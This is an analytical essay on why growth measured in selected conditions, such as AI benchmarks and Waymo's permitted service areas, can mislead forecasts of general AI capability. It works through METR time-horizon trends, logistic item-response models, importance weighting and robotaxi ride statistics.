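# Why growth in selected conditions misleads forecasts of general AI capability

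## Curated domains and the forecasts built on them

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often extend a growth curve into the future. The curve tracks a quantity such as a test score, a count of taxi rides or the length of task a system can finish. Most of these quantities are measured in conditions chosen because systems do well in them or because results there are easy to score. For example, driverless taxis carry passengers on streets their operators selected, and language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are scored on questions with an answer key. Growth in such conditions can be fast and real, but a forecast of general capability also covers all other conditions, and researchers disagree about how much they can infer about those from growth in the selected ones.

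The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, a forecast about AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps without human help. The best agents succeeded about 80% of the time on well-specified software tasks that take a human expert 30 minutes, and the length of task they could finish at that success rate had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. If the trend continues, agents will finish projects lasting hours by 2027 or 2028 and projects lasting days by 2030. Bengio and colleagues warn that the test tasks leave out messy features of real software work, such as incomplete information, and that it is unclear how far the gains will extend to fields where performance is hard to assess.

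### The inference in four steps

The reasoning that leads from a curve to a date goes like this:

1. A quantity grows fast in a curated domain.
2. Observers read the growth as rising competence in the system.
3. They read that competence as general, so that it covers tasks nobody measured.
4. They extend the curve to the date at which it reaches a level that matters.

In November 2026, one result went through all of these steps in less than a week. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had placed staff inside the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models "on well-specified tasks" at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR based this on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines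 many test scores into one scale. It estimated that scores on the index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

On the day of publication, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before, without mentioning the restriction to well-specified tasks. Four days later, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a "naive extrapolation" put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, perhaps less than a year away. The next day, the forecasting group AI Futures Project revised its forecast dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues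 (2026) now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and they named METR's result as their biggest single source.

None of these people relied on the index alone. METR's staff also held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. Lifland and colleagues ran several other extrapolations, including one from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI had automated. But outside readers can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

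### Terms

A *curated domain* is a set of conditions or tasks selected, by people or by circumstances, so that a system does well on them or can be scored on them. One example is Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations on which speech recognisers came to match human transcribers. The *target distribution* is the full range of conditions or tasks that a forecast is about, in their real proportions. For a speech recogniser sold to the public, it includes strong accents, cheap microphones and people talking over each other, as often as these occur.

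Engineers who build driverless vehicles call a curated domain an *operational design domain*. It consists of the roads, speeds, weather and hours they designed the system for, so a robotaxi service that runs only on mapped city streets and stops for snow has a fairly narrow one. In AI research the usual curated domain is a *benchmark*, which Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes as curated data, tasks and metrics that serve as a proxy for real-world performance. GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, is an example.

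*Doubling time* is how long a growing quantity takes to double. A quantity that starts at q₀ and doubles every T months reaches q₀ × 2^(t/T) after t months. Going from 30-minute tasks to 16-hour tasks, about two working days, takes five doublings, or 35 months if each takes seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's best-known plot, which would shorten the wait to 20 months. A forecast date is therefore very sensitive to the doubling time, apart from any question about what the trend measures.

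*External validity* is how far a test result holds outside the test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives an example from SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software repairs, where project maintainers would have refused to merge nearly half of the solutions that passed the automatic checks.

### What a curve may measure

People use "progress" for curves that measure different things: how much a system is used, how well it does the selected tasks, and how well it would do all the tasks in the target distribution. For a robotaxi, these would be the number of paid rides, the share of trips inside the service area that the car completes safely and without help, and the quality of its driving anywhere a licensed person might go.

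Use of an AI system can grow without any change in its competence. An operator that doubles its fleet can double its rides with the same software, and a price cut or a new permit has a similar effect, so the steep growth of rides at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, does not by itself show how much better the cars drive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) nonetheless offers AI companies' revenue as one way to estimate when AI will automate programming. Revenue is some evidence of competence, since customers rarely keep paying for a tool that fails them, but it also grows when a company sells an unchanged product to more people.

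A benchmark can precisely measure performance on selected tasks, but forecasters have to infer performance on the whole target distribution because nobody observes it. Pooling many benchmarks helps only to a limited extent, since even a wider sample includes only things that people know how to test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many tests on a single capability scale but acknowledges that the collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, that benchmarks fall far short of covering all economically useful tasks, and that the resulting scores "may not fully represent general, real-world capabilities".

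### Three sources of selection

Operators choose where to deploy AI systems. A robotaxi company picks the cities, streets, hours and weather it operates in, and has good safety and cost reasons to start where driving is easiest, so its statistics describe those conditions. Similar selection occurs when office staff give an AI system the jobs it does well and do the rest themselves.

The newsletter Understanding AI observes that METR's test, like most AI benchmarks, uses tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easily verified. A task with no agreed right answer, or one whose outcome takes two years to appear, is hard to grade and tends to be left out. This selection matters even if no one intends a flattering result. METR has been trying to widen its range of tasks. In November 2026, its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended ones in *AI R&D-relevant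 model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Developers train models on material that resembles the tests. In the simplest case, benchmark questions end up in the training data and the model memorises the answers. Bengio and colleagues call this data contamination and note that most developers neither track nor disclose it. Training can also favour benchmark tasks without any leaked questions. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts, needs some way to recognise success, so it has driven gains mainly in tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Newsroom America reports that it is harder to apply to work like choosing a new research direction. Tasks with easily checked results are therefore both more likely to be included in benchmarks and easier to train on.

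These sources call for different remedies. An operator can expand into harder streets, and its statistics will begin to cover them. Researchers can add harder tasks, which improves the benchmark without changing the systems. Training is harder to correct for because it changes the system itself. A model may become much better at all tasks with an answer key and only a little better at the rest, and a new benchmark with an answer key will not reveal the difference. Companies may also differ in how much they tune their models this way. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations, one of which was that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

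### What "general capability" means in a forecast

Nguyen argues that "intelligence" covers several properties, including learning, planning, reasoning and efficiency, and that people who disagree about whether AI systems are intelligent are often considering different properties. Forecasters mostly avoid this problem by defining a target in terms of work, but their targets differ widely.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed AI researchers in the autumn of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey on the subject. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*, and the 50% date was 2116. These dates are old by the standards of the field,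 but the gap between them is more instructive, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 also produced gaps of more than sixty years. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. They suggest that respondents may have thought through particular cases when answering the occupation question, because it followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, or that they had physical work in mind for occupations but not for tasks.

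*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from 2019, used the looser target of machines that collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This target could be met much earlier than "every task", which requires machines to master even the slowest task. Suppose that of 100 tasks, machines master 95 by 2030 and the last one in 2070. They would meet the 90% target by 2030 but the "every task" target only in 2070, and faster progress on the 95 would not change the second date. A curve drawn from the easier tasks could therefore be an excellent guide to when machines will meet the 90% target but nearly useless for the "every task" target.

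Recent forecasts aim at narrower targets again. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say an Automated Coder exists once the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the November update by Lifland and colleagues, a Superhuman AI Researcher exists roughly when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. Neither target requires AI to do unrelated jobs such as nursing or plumbing. The hard parts of coding or research still matter, since no human remains to do them. But unlike a target that covers "every task", these depend on a company's overall preference, so great speed at routine work could make up for some weakness in judgment. The same group also has a much broader target, AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, and gives it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

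Coding benchmarks are the benchmarks most closely related to the Automated Coder, but even they are only loosely related to it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say they do not know what *time horizon* (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent completes with a stated probability) would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite time horizon would.

### The case for relying on narrow curves

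Many forecasters know all this and use the curves anyway, for reasons that deserve a fair hearing. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) takes the view that the trend in coding time horizons is flawed and is still the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. The claim is comparative, and the main alternative is expert opinion, which has problems of its own. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, the 50% date for "every task" moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and a change of wording moved it by about seventy. Next to that, a measured trend that has held for six years looks solid. (By August the group had found an indicator it liked better, the speed-up that AI gives to working programmers.)

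Tests can also understate ability. An agent that could do an online task may fail because a pop-up or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) blocks it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* points out that the agent's score may then poorly predict what it would do without the obstacle.

There is also evidence that AI abilities rise together. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard, using the 96 model configurations that had scores on all of them. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, where 1 would mean that they ranked the models identically. Factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind many scores, found one dominant factor that accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks share. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use, but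 they did not form a separate factor. A forecaster can therefore learn a good deal about how a model will do on simulated office work from its results on academic questions.

It is less clear how much this supports the forecasts. The dominant factor partly tracks release date, as expected if newer models are better at most things, although adjusting for date lowered its share by only about 15 percentage points. A model with several factors also predicted the work-like scores slightly better than a single factor did, at least with the statistical methods that fitted best. More important, all twelve are benchmarks, and Zhu does not study effects in the wider economy. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that scores on capability tests with different labels, such as knowledge and reasoning, agree as strongly as scores on tests with the same label. That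 might reflect a general ability, or the tests might share whatever makes a task easy to turn into a test.

A forecast based on a narrow benchmark can still predict the rate of real-world progress if the ratio between benchmark and real-world results stays constant, even if that ratio is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that benchmark scores imply, at 80% success, with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI use inside the two companies. The benchmark task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If those ratios held steady, they would only delay the forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or just under three years at seven months each. But Naam says the ratios are growing, and that OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If he is right, the benchmark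 growth rate is misleading too, and adding a fixed delay will not correct the forecast. However, four months is a short record, and the company data are also selected, because employees decide which jobs to give the AI.

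## How selection separates a growth curve from competence

A small mathematical model shows when the gap between benchmark and real-world results stays constant, when it grows, as Naam says it does, and why the benchmark curve can look the same in both cases.

### Success as a weighted sum

Sort the tasks in a target distribution into *difficulty groups*, each made up of tasks of similar difficulty. Let sₖ(t) be the share of tasks in group k that a system completes at time t, and let wₖ be the group's share of all tasks, so that the weights add up to 1. The overall success rate is

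S(t) = Σ wₖ sₖ(t)

The overall success rate is the sum of each group's success rate multiplied by its weight. Suppose a driverless car completes 99% of its trips in dry weather and 60% in snow. Its overall rate is 98.6% in a city where 1% of trips are in snow and 95.1% in a city where 10% are, although the car is the same in both.

Choosing a curated domain changes each group's weight but not its success rate, at least until developers start training for that domain. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives each of a benchmark's n questions a weight of 1/n at its own level of difficulty. It defines the mismatch W between a benchmark and a target as the average distance the questions would have to move along the difficulty scale to turn the benchmark's mix into the target's. If the difference in performance between two systems, which could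 be the same product at two dates, changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, then their difference on the benchmark is within L × W of their difference on the target.

This limits how much benchmark growth can differ from real growth, but the limit is hard to use because a forecaster who has only the benchmark cannot know L. L depends on how unevenly the gains are spread over all difficulties, including those the benchmark doesn't test.

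Sun and colleagues also compared each of 25 popular benchmarks with an even spread of difficulties, since they had no particular target in mind. The mismatch was at least 10% of the difficulty range for ten benchmarks, and the largest, for a set of school science questions, was about 18%. Because they had rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1, these figures leave out any task harder than the benchmark's hardest question.

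### The logistic success curve

To describe growth, the weighted sum needs a rule for how success in each group changes as a system improves. The usual choice is the logistic curve:

s = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability and b is the difficulty of the task, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the system succeeds half the time. One unit of extra ability raises that to 73%, two units to 88% and three to 95%, while a system three units short succeeds 5% of the time. The odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures, are e^(θ − b), so each extra unit of ability multiplies them by about 2.7.

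The curve comes from item response theory, the statistics that psychologists developed for scoring tests, whose questions are called "items". Sijtsma and Junker (2006), in *Item Response Theory*, trace its roots to Thurstone's work in the 1920s on how people compare two stimuli, and to Lord's 1952 model, in which each question has its own curve relating a hidden ability to the chance of a correct answer. Lord based his curves on the normal distribution. The logistic version above is Georg Rasch's model.

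In slightly different notation, Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, wrote the chance of a correct answer as pq/(1 + pq), where p describes the person and q how easy the question is. Substituting e^θ for p and e^−b for q gives the formula above. Rasch valued the model because it separates ability from difficulty. An examiner can estimate how hard the questions are without knowing the test-takers' abilities, using only their total scores, and can estimate ability in the same way without knowing the difficulties.

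AI researchers have adopted the method with few changes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits a logistic curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It uses whole benchmarks in place of single questions and fits a separate steepness for each benchmark.

Sijtsma and Junker list three assumptions behind most such models: more ability never lowers the chance of success; once ability is known, the answer to one question gives no further information about the answer to another; and a single ability is enough to account for performance on all the questions. The last matters most for forecasts because it lets a forecaster measure ability on easy tasks and calculate success on hard ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* adopts it for simplicity but acknowledges that it is not strictly true of AI models.

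### A six-year example

In this example, easy tasks have difficulty b = 0, medium tasks b = 3 and hard tasks b = 6. A system starts with an ability of 0 and gains one unit a year. The curated domain is 90% easy tasks and 10% medium tasks, with no hard ones. The target distribution is 40% easy, 30% medium and 30% hard.

At the start, the system completes 50% of easy tasks, 4.7% of medium ones and 0.2% of hard ones. Its curated score is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 4.7%, or about 45%. Its target score is about 21%.

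After six years its ability is 6, and the three success rates are 99.8%, 95.3% and 50%. The two scores are then:

- curated: 0.9 × 99.8% + 0.1 × 95.3% = 99.3%
- target: 0.4 × 99.8% + 0.3 × 95.3% + 0.3 × 50% = 83.5%

This is World A. World B is the same except that ability on the hard tasks rises by only 0.3 a year. After six years that ability is 1.8, 4.2 short of the difficulty, and the system completes 1.5% of the hard tasks. The target score is 0.4 × 99.8% + 0.3 × 95.3% + 0.3 × 1.5%, or 68.9%. The curated score is still 99.3%.

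| Year | Curated score, both worlds | Target score, World A | Target score, World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 82% | 44% | 43% |
| 4 | 96% | 65% | 61% |
| 6 | 99% | 83% | 69% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 96% | 71% |

Hard tasks have zero weight in the curated score, so the score is identical in the two worlds. More years of curated data or more careful measurement would not help tell them apart. Yet the forecasts should differ greatly, because the target score reaches 90% after just under seven years in World A and about 22 years in World B.

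Sun and colleagues also prove that if a system improves only within a stretch of difficulty where a benchmark has no questions, no statistical test on that benchmark can reliably detect the improvement, however often one repeats the run. They worry mainly that developers will miss real progress and abandon a promising training run, but such a gap can also hide a lack of progress. Large gaps are common. In eight of the 25 benchmarks, the largest gap covered at least a tenth of the difficulty range. In AIME24 and AIME25, two 30-question benchmarks of contest mathematics that developers often use to monitor training, the five largest gaps together covered about half of the range.

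A curated curve can overstate progress at one stage and understate it at another. In the first two years of the example, the curated score gains 36 points and the target score about 22. Between years four and six, the curated score is close to its maximum and gains only 4 points, while the target score gains 19 in World A and 7 in World B. Someone who watched only the curated score in those years would conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

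Even after three years, the full target score differs little between the two worlds. It is 55% in World A and 53% in World B, a difference that ordinary noise could hide. Scoring the hard group separately makes the difference much clearer, because the system would complete about 24 of 500 hard tasks in World A and 3 in World B. This method does require some successes on hard tasks, though. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high and very uncertain, because most models still score near the bottom of the curve, where it is almost flat.

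Predicting where a single curve will go is a different, more familiar problem. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, whose growth METR had described as exponential. The S-curve fit the points more closely and implied that the moment of fastest growth had already passed, in June 2025. The paper claimed only that the data could not rule out either shape, not that a plateau was certain. METR's plot has since continued to climb with later models, which is evidence against an early plateau. Waiting helped there because new models added points to the disputed curve, but in the six-year example the curve is the same in both worlds, so more points on it would not help tell them apart.

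### Level gap and rate gap

The difference between the two worlds is clearest in the logarithm of the odds, which for the logistic curve is simply θ − b. If ability on group k starts at 0 and rises by rₖ a year, the log-odds of success in that group are rₖt − bₖ. The distance between the easiest group (1) and the hardest (3) is therefore

(b₃ − b₁) + (r₁ − r₃)t

In World A the two rates are equal, so the second term is zero and the distance stays at 6. The odds of success on an easy task are e⁶, or about 400, times the odds on a hard one. This is a *level gap*, in which the odds of success on harder tasks are lower by a constant factor but improve at the same rate. In World B the distance is 6 + 0.7t, so the factor grows from about 400 to about 27,000 after six years. This is a *rate gap*, in which performance on harder tasks improves more slowly.

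A level gap amounts to a fixed delay. In World A, the hard group reaches any given success rate exactly six years after the easy group. In World B, the hard group takes 20 years to reach 50%, a rate the easy group exceeded from the start, and it reaches 90% about 25 years after the easy group.

Raw percentages are a poor guide to which gap is present. In World A, the easy group leads the hard group by 50 percentage points at the start, about 90 after three years and 50 again after six. The distance in ability stays the same throughout, but the percentage gap widens and then narrows because the curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. An observer might wrongly report that the hard tasks had fallen behind and then caught up.

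METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* contains real examples that resemble both a level gap and a rate gap. METR fits logistic curves in which difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human, so a fixed difference in ability becomes a fixed ratio of task lengths. AI agents that operate a computer through its screen or browser show a level gap. In early 2025, their time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks but were growing at a similar speed, which put them about two years behind. Tesla's driver-assistance software, which METR measured by a different method, seems to show a rate gap. It improved by about 0.6 doublings a year, when horizons in software and reasoning were doubling every two to six months. METR cautioned that data on any single benchmark were noisy, and it did not know which sort of gap separates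 benchmarks in general from real work.

The choice of scale can make it hard to tell whether two abilities are growing at different rates. Ability has no natural zero or unit, as *BRIDGE* (2026) points out, but equal rates remain equal when either one is changed. Stretching one part of the scale more than another can make equal rates look unequal. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's software tasks and found that tasks taking a human between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If one kind of work is in the easy stretch and another is beyond it, their task lengths can grow at different speeds while the underlying abilities rise together.

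### Growth without competence

So far the curve has at least measured success. A robotaxi company's ride count measures volume instead:

rides = vehicles × rides per vehicle

Growth factors multiply in the same way. If a company expands from 500 cars to 2,000 and each car goes from 100 rides a week to 150, weekly rides rise sixfold, from 50,000 to 300,000. That factor of six is the fourfold growth in cars multiplied by the 1.5-fold growth in rides per car, and the calculation doesn't include the success rate.

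Better driving may still explain some of the growth, for instance if a regulator allowed more cars because of a good safety record. Counting failures helps to settle this. If the cars drive no better than before on the same streets, six times as many rides will produce roughly six times as many failures. If the number of failures has stayed constant, the failure rate per ride has fallen to a sixth of what it was, which is evidence of competence.

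Growth from a small base looks dramatic in percentage terms. Suppose a service begins with 1,000 rides a week and adds 10,000 to its weekly total every year. It grows by 1,000% in the first year, 91% in the second and 48% in the third, although it adds the same number each time. A forecaster who assumed the first year's elevenfold growth would repeat would expect 121,000 weekly rides after two years, but the service would have only 21,000.

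The same caution applies to success rates, but their growth can still show how fast ability is improving. Near the bottom of the logistic curve, the success rate is almost exactly e^(θ − b), so steady gains in ability make it grow exponentially. In World A, the success rate on hard tasks rises sevenfold in the first two years, from 0.25% to 1.8%, and the system still fails more than 98% of them. The sevenfold rise is a bad guide to the level of performance, but it does reflect faster improvement than in World B, where the success rate less than doubles over the same period. Percentage growth from a tiny base can therefore be useful to forecasters who have enough tasks to measure it and do not expect the exponential phase to last.

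The order of expansion matters too. Suppose the three difficulty groups are now areas of a country, with 40% of trips in easy areas, 30% in medium ones and 30% in hard ones. An operator opens an area once its cars complete 95% of trips there, which requires ability to exceed difficulty by about 2.9. The easy areas open shortly before the end of year three and the medium ones three years later, raising coverage from 40% to 70%. A line through those two points reaches 100% around year nine. That forecast is correct in World A, but in World B the hard areas open only after almost 30 years, a delay that a forecaster could not foresee from the first two openings.

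Expansion can also make a system look worse than it is. A change in the overall score has two parts:

change in S = Σ wₖ × (change in sₖ) + Σ sₖ × (change in wₖ)

with the old weights in the first sum and the new success rates in the second. The first sum is the gain in competence and the second is the effect of a different mix. Suppose the operator in World A serves the curated mix in year four and the full target mix in year six. Its overall success rate falls from 96% to 83%, even though the cars have improved in every group. The gain in competence adds about 4 points, and the harder mix takes away about 16. An outsider who saw only the overall rate could mistake a bold expansion for a decline in quality.

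### Reweighting and its limit

An analyst who knows the weights can try to undo the selection. Statisticians call it *distribution shift* when they collect data under one set of conditions and want to use it under another. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) deals with the most convenient form, covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome does not. In the weighted-sum model, the wₖ change and the sₖ stay the same.

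The standard correction, *importance weighting*, multiplies each observation by the ratio of its group's share in the target to that group's share in the data. In the six-year example, each easy task counts 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 times and each medium task counts 0.3/0.1 = 3 times. If the target contained only those two groups, the correction would recover the true score, apart from sampling error.

For the hard group, the ratio is 0.3/0, which is undefined. Based on the year-six curated data, easy and medium tasks contribute 68.5 points to the target score. Hard tasks could add between 0 and 30 points, so the target score lies between 68.5% and 98.5%. World B is near the bottom of that range and World A is in the middle. Increasing the curated test from a thousand tasks to a million would not narrow the range.

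If the available weights add up to only 0.7, dividing them by 0.7 so that they add up to 1 assumes that the system does as well on the missing group as on the average of the others. An analyst can easily overlook this assumption because the division is a natural step and the result, 98%, is reassuring.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states the general condition that the data must cover every region where the target distribution has any weight. Otherwise, no method can reliably find the true performance on the target without further assumptions. Causal inference has the same requirement, called positivity, as *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) notes.

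A little data from a group is better than none, but the resulting estimate is noisy. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 test tasks are hard and the target share of hard tasks is still 30%. Each hard task counts 30 times, so one additional success raises the estimated target score by three percentage points. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) examines a compromise that moves the ratios closer to 1. This reduces the noise but leaves part of the selection uncorrected, and the best balance depends on features of the problem that analysts usually don't know.

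Two further conditions are hard to meet in forecasts of general capability. First, the analyst must know the target weights, and nobody has a list of all economically useful tasks with their proportions. Even when samples from both distributions are available, the ratios between them are hard to estimate for complex, high-dimensional data. *Mandoline* (2021) lists this as one of the method's two main obstacles, along with missing regions. Second, the success rates within each group must be the same inside and outside the curated domain, and training on material that resembles a benchmark breaks this condition.

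A forecaster needs to fill the empty group with an assumption or with data. The logistic model assumes that one ability governs all tasks, so it predicts that a system with θ = 6 on easy and medium tasks will complete half of the hard ones, for a target score of 83%. This score is correct in World A but almost 15 points too high in World B. A modest amount of data works better than this assumption. Testing the system on a random sample of 100 hard tasks would narrow the 30-point range to about 6 points in World A, at 95% confidence, and to less in World B.

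## The growth of robotaxi rides inside permitted areas

Driverless cars are a useful test of forecasts made from selected conditions because the dates in many early forecasts have passed. *AGI Has Been Delayed*, written by the roboticist Rodney Brooks in the spring of 2019, reviewed several of these forecasts, quoting an article by the journalist Victor Luckerson. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, predicted in 2015 that Teslas would have "complete autonomy" by 2017. In 2016 he expected a Tesla to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017, and in 2017 he expected that people would be able to sleep in their Teslas in about two years. In April 2019 he told investors that a million Teslas would be on the road the next year with hardware so reliable that nobody would need to pay attention. Chris Urmson, who had led the Google project that became Waymo, once hoped that driverless cars would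 be so common by 2020 that his son would not need a licence.

Much of the visible evidence at the time came from easy driving. A reporter for Fortune (2019) had a flawless ride in a Waymo near Phoenix, but the company had picked a sunny weekday morning and a straight route on wide avenues with speed limits of at most 45 mph. Traffic was light, and safety drivers still rode in the cars. A reader later offered Brooks a ride in a Tesla that steered itself along a Massachusetts motorway at 75 mph. Brooks replied that he had followed the field since 1987, when a German engineer announced that his car had driven itself on the autobahn at 90 km/h. He wrote that driverless cars had been delayed because "average case performance does not include edge case performance".

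Brooks predicted that on the last day of 2020 no Tesla taxis would be carrying paying passengers on ordinary streets without a safety driver, and he was right. Levin reports in *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* that in March 2026 Tesla's robotaxi service still ran only in Austin, where most of its cars had a human backup.

Urmson's later forecasts were more accurate. By 2019 he expected small deployments within five years, followed by a gradual spread over 30 to 50 years. The small deployments arrived on time, but with fewer vehicles than he expected. In interviews that a reader quoted under Brooks's post, Urmson spoke of tens of thousands of vehicles within those five years. In August 2024 Waymo was the only company selling robotaxi rides in the United States, and CleanTechnica put its fleet at just over 700.

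### Weekly rides and their extrapolation

Waymo's service now meets all but one of the conditions Brooks set in 2019. It still can't take passengers everywhere an ordinary taxi goes. People now extrapolate from its ride count instead. Waymo gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 (Oh, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*), 100,000 that August (Fortune, 2024), 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026 (both from Levin).

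| Date | Weekly paid rides | Rides added per month since previous date | Doubling time at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | – | – |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 17,000 | 3 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 19,000 | 6 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 23,000 | 11 months |

Robotaxi rides rose tenfold in 22 months from a small base, and the growth was closer to linear than exponential. The doubling time lengthened at every step, while the number of rides added each month changed much less.

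The choice of curve makes a large difference to the forecast for the end of 2026, nine months after the last row:

- The trend over all 22 months gives 500,000 × 10^(9/22), or about 1.3 million rides a week.
- The trend since April 2025 gives 500,000 × 2^(9/11), or about 0.9 million.
- A straight line at the latest pace gives about 0.7 million.

Waymo wrote in its *2025 year in review* (2025) that it was on a path to one million rides a week by the end of 2026. That target lies between the two exponential forecasts, so anyone who checked it against the published figures would have found it reasonable.

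The two exponential forecasts implied about 1.2 million and 0.8 million rides a week by mid-November 2026. That month, a Waymo spokesperson gave a figure of "more than half a million" trips in Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the same round number as in March.

This figure is a lower bound and covered only surface streets. Waymo's public numbers are too coarse to show month-to-month changes. Waymo reported more than 450,000 weekly trips in its *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), a filing dated 28 January. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the number as over 400,000, presumably because it had rounded down further. Tiger Global, an investor, had already estimated 450,000 in early December, according to Newsio's *Waymo crosses 450,000 weekly paid rides as Alphabet robotaxi unit widens lead* (2025).

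Other measures kept rising after March. The forecasting service FutureSearch (2026) reports that weekly driverless miles rose from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million in late November, while the fleet grew from 3,871 cars in June to 4,488 in November and the number of cities from 11 in April to 15 in October. It infers that Waymo was really giving between 550,000 and 700,000 rides a week. It also notes that Alphabet gave no weekly ride figure on its earnings calls in July and October.

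Miles are a poor substitute for rides, however. California requires operators to report both, and Hubbard (2026) analysed the third-quarter figures in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo drove 18% more miles in the state than in the second quarter but gave 3% fewer rides. The share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that Waymo may have been preparing new territory, or that cars may have been badly distributed after an interruption to freeway service.

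The California data also confirm that growth had slowed. Rides reached a record of about 357,000 a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the previous weekly peak, in April. The exponential trends would have added 37% and 69% over those five months. Newer cities outside California may have grown faster, but the state accounted for about two-thirds of Waymo's rides in the spring, so a slowdown there has a large effect on the national total. One million rides a week by the end of December now looks very unlikely. FutureSearch's median forecast for the figure that Alphabet will report early in 2027 is 650,000, which is below even the straight-line projection.

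### More cars, busier cars and new areas

Waymo does not publish its fleet size and ride count on the same dates, but growth since August 2024 can be roughly divided into growth in the number of cars and growth in rides per car. That month, about 700 cars gave 100,000 rides a week, or about 140 per car, which is 20 a day.

By March 2026 weekly rides had grown fivefold. Waymo said it had 3,000 cars in February, and in early May it recalled about 3,800, the Miami Herald reported. The fleet had therefore grown by a factor of between 4.3 and 5.4. Each car provided between 130 and 170 rides a week, so rides per car could have risen by a fifth or fallen slightly. Either way, nearly all of the growth in rides came from adding cars.

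Many of those cars went to cities that Waymo already served. At the start of 2025, it had commercial service in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. In September 2026, those three metropolitan areas had at least 2,600 of its roughly 3,800 cars, according to a Bloomberg breakdown reproduced in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). The eleven newer areas made up about half of the total service area but had less than a third of the cars.

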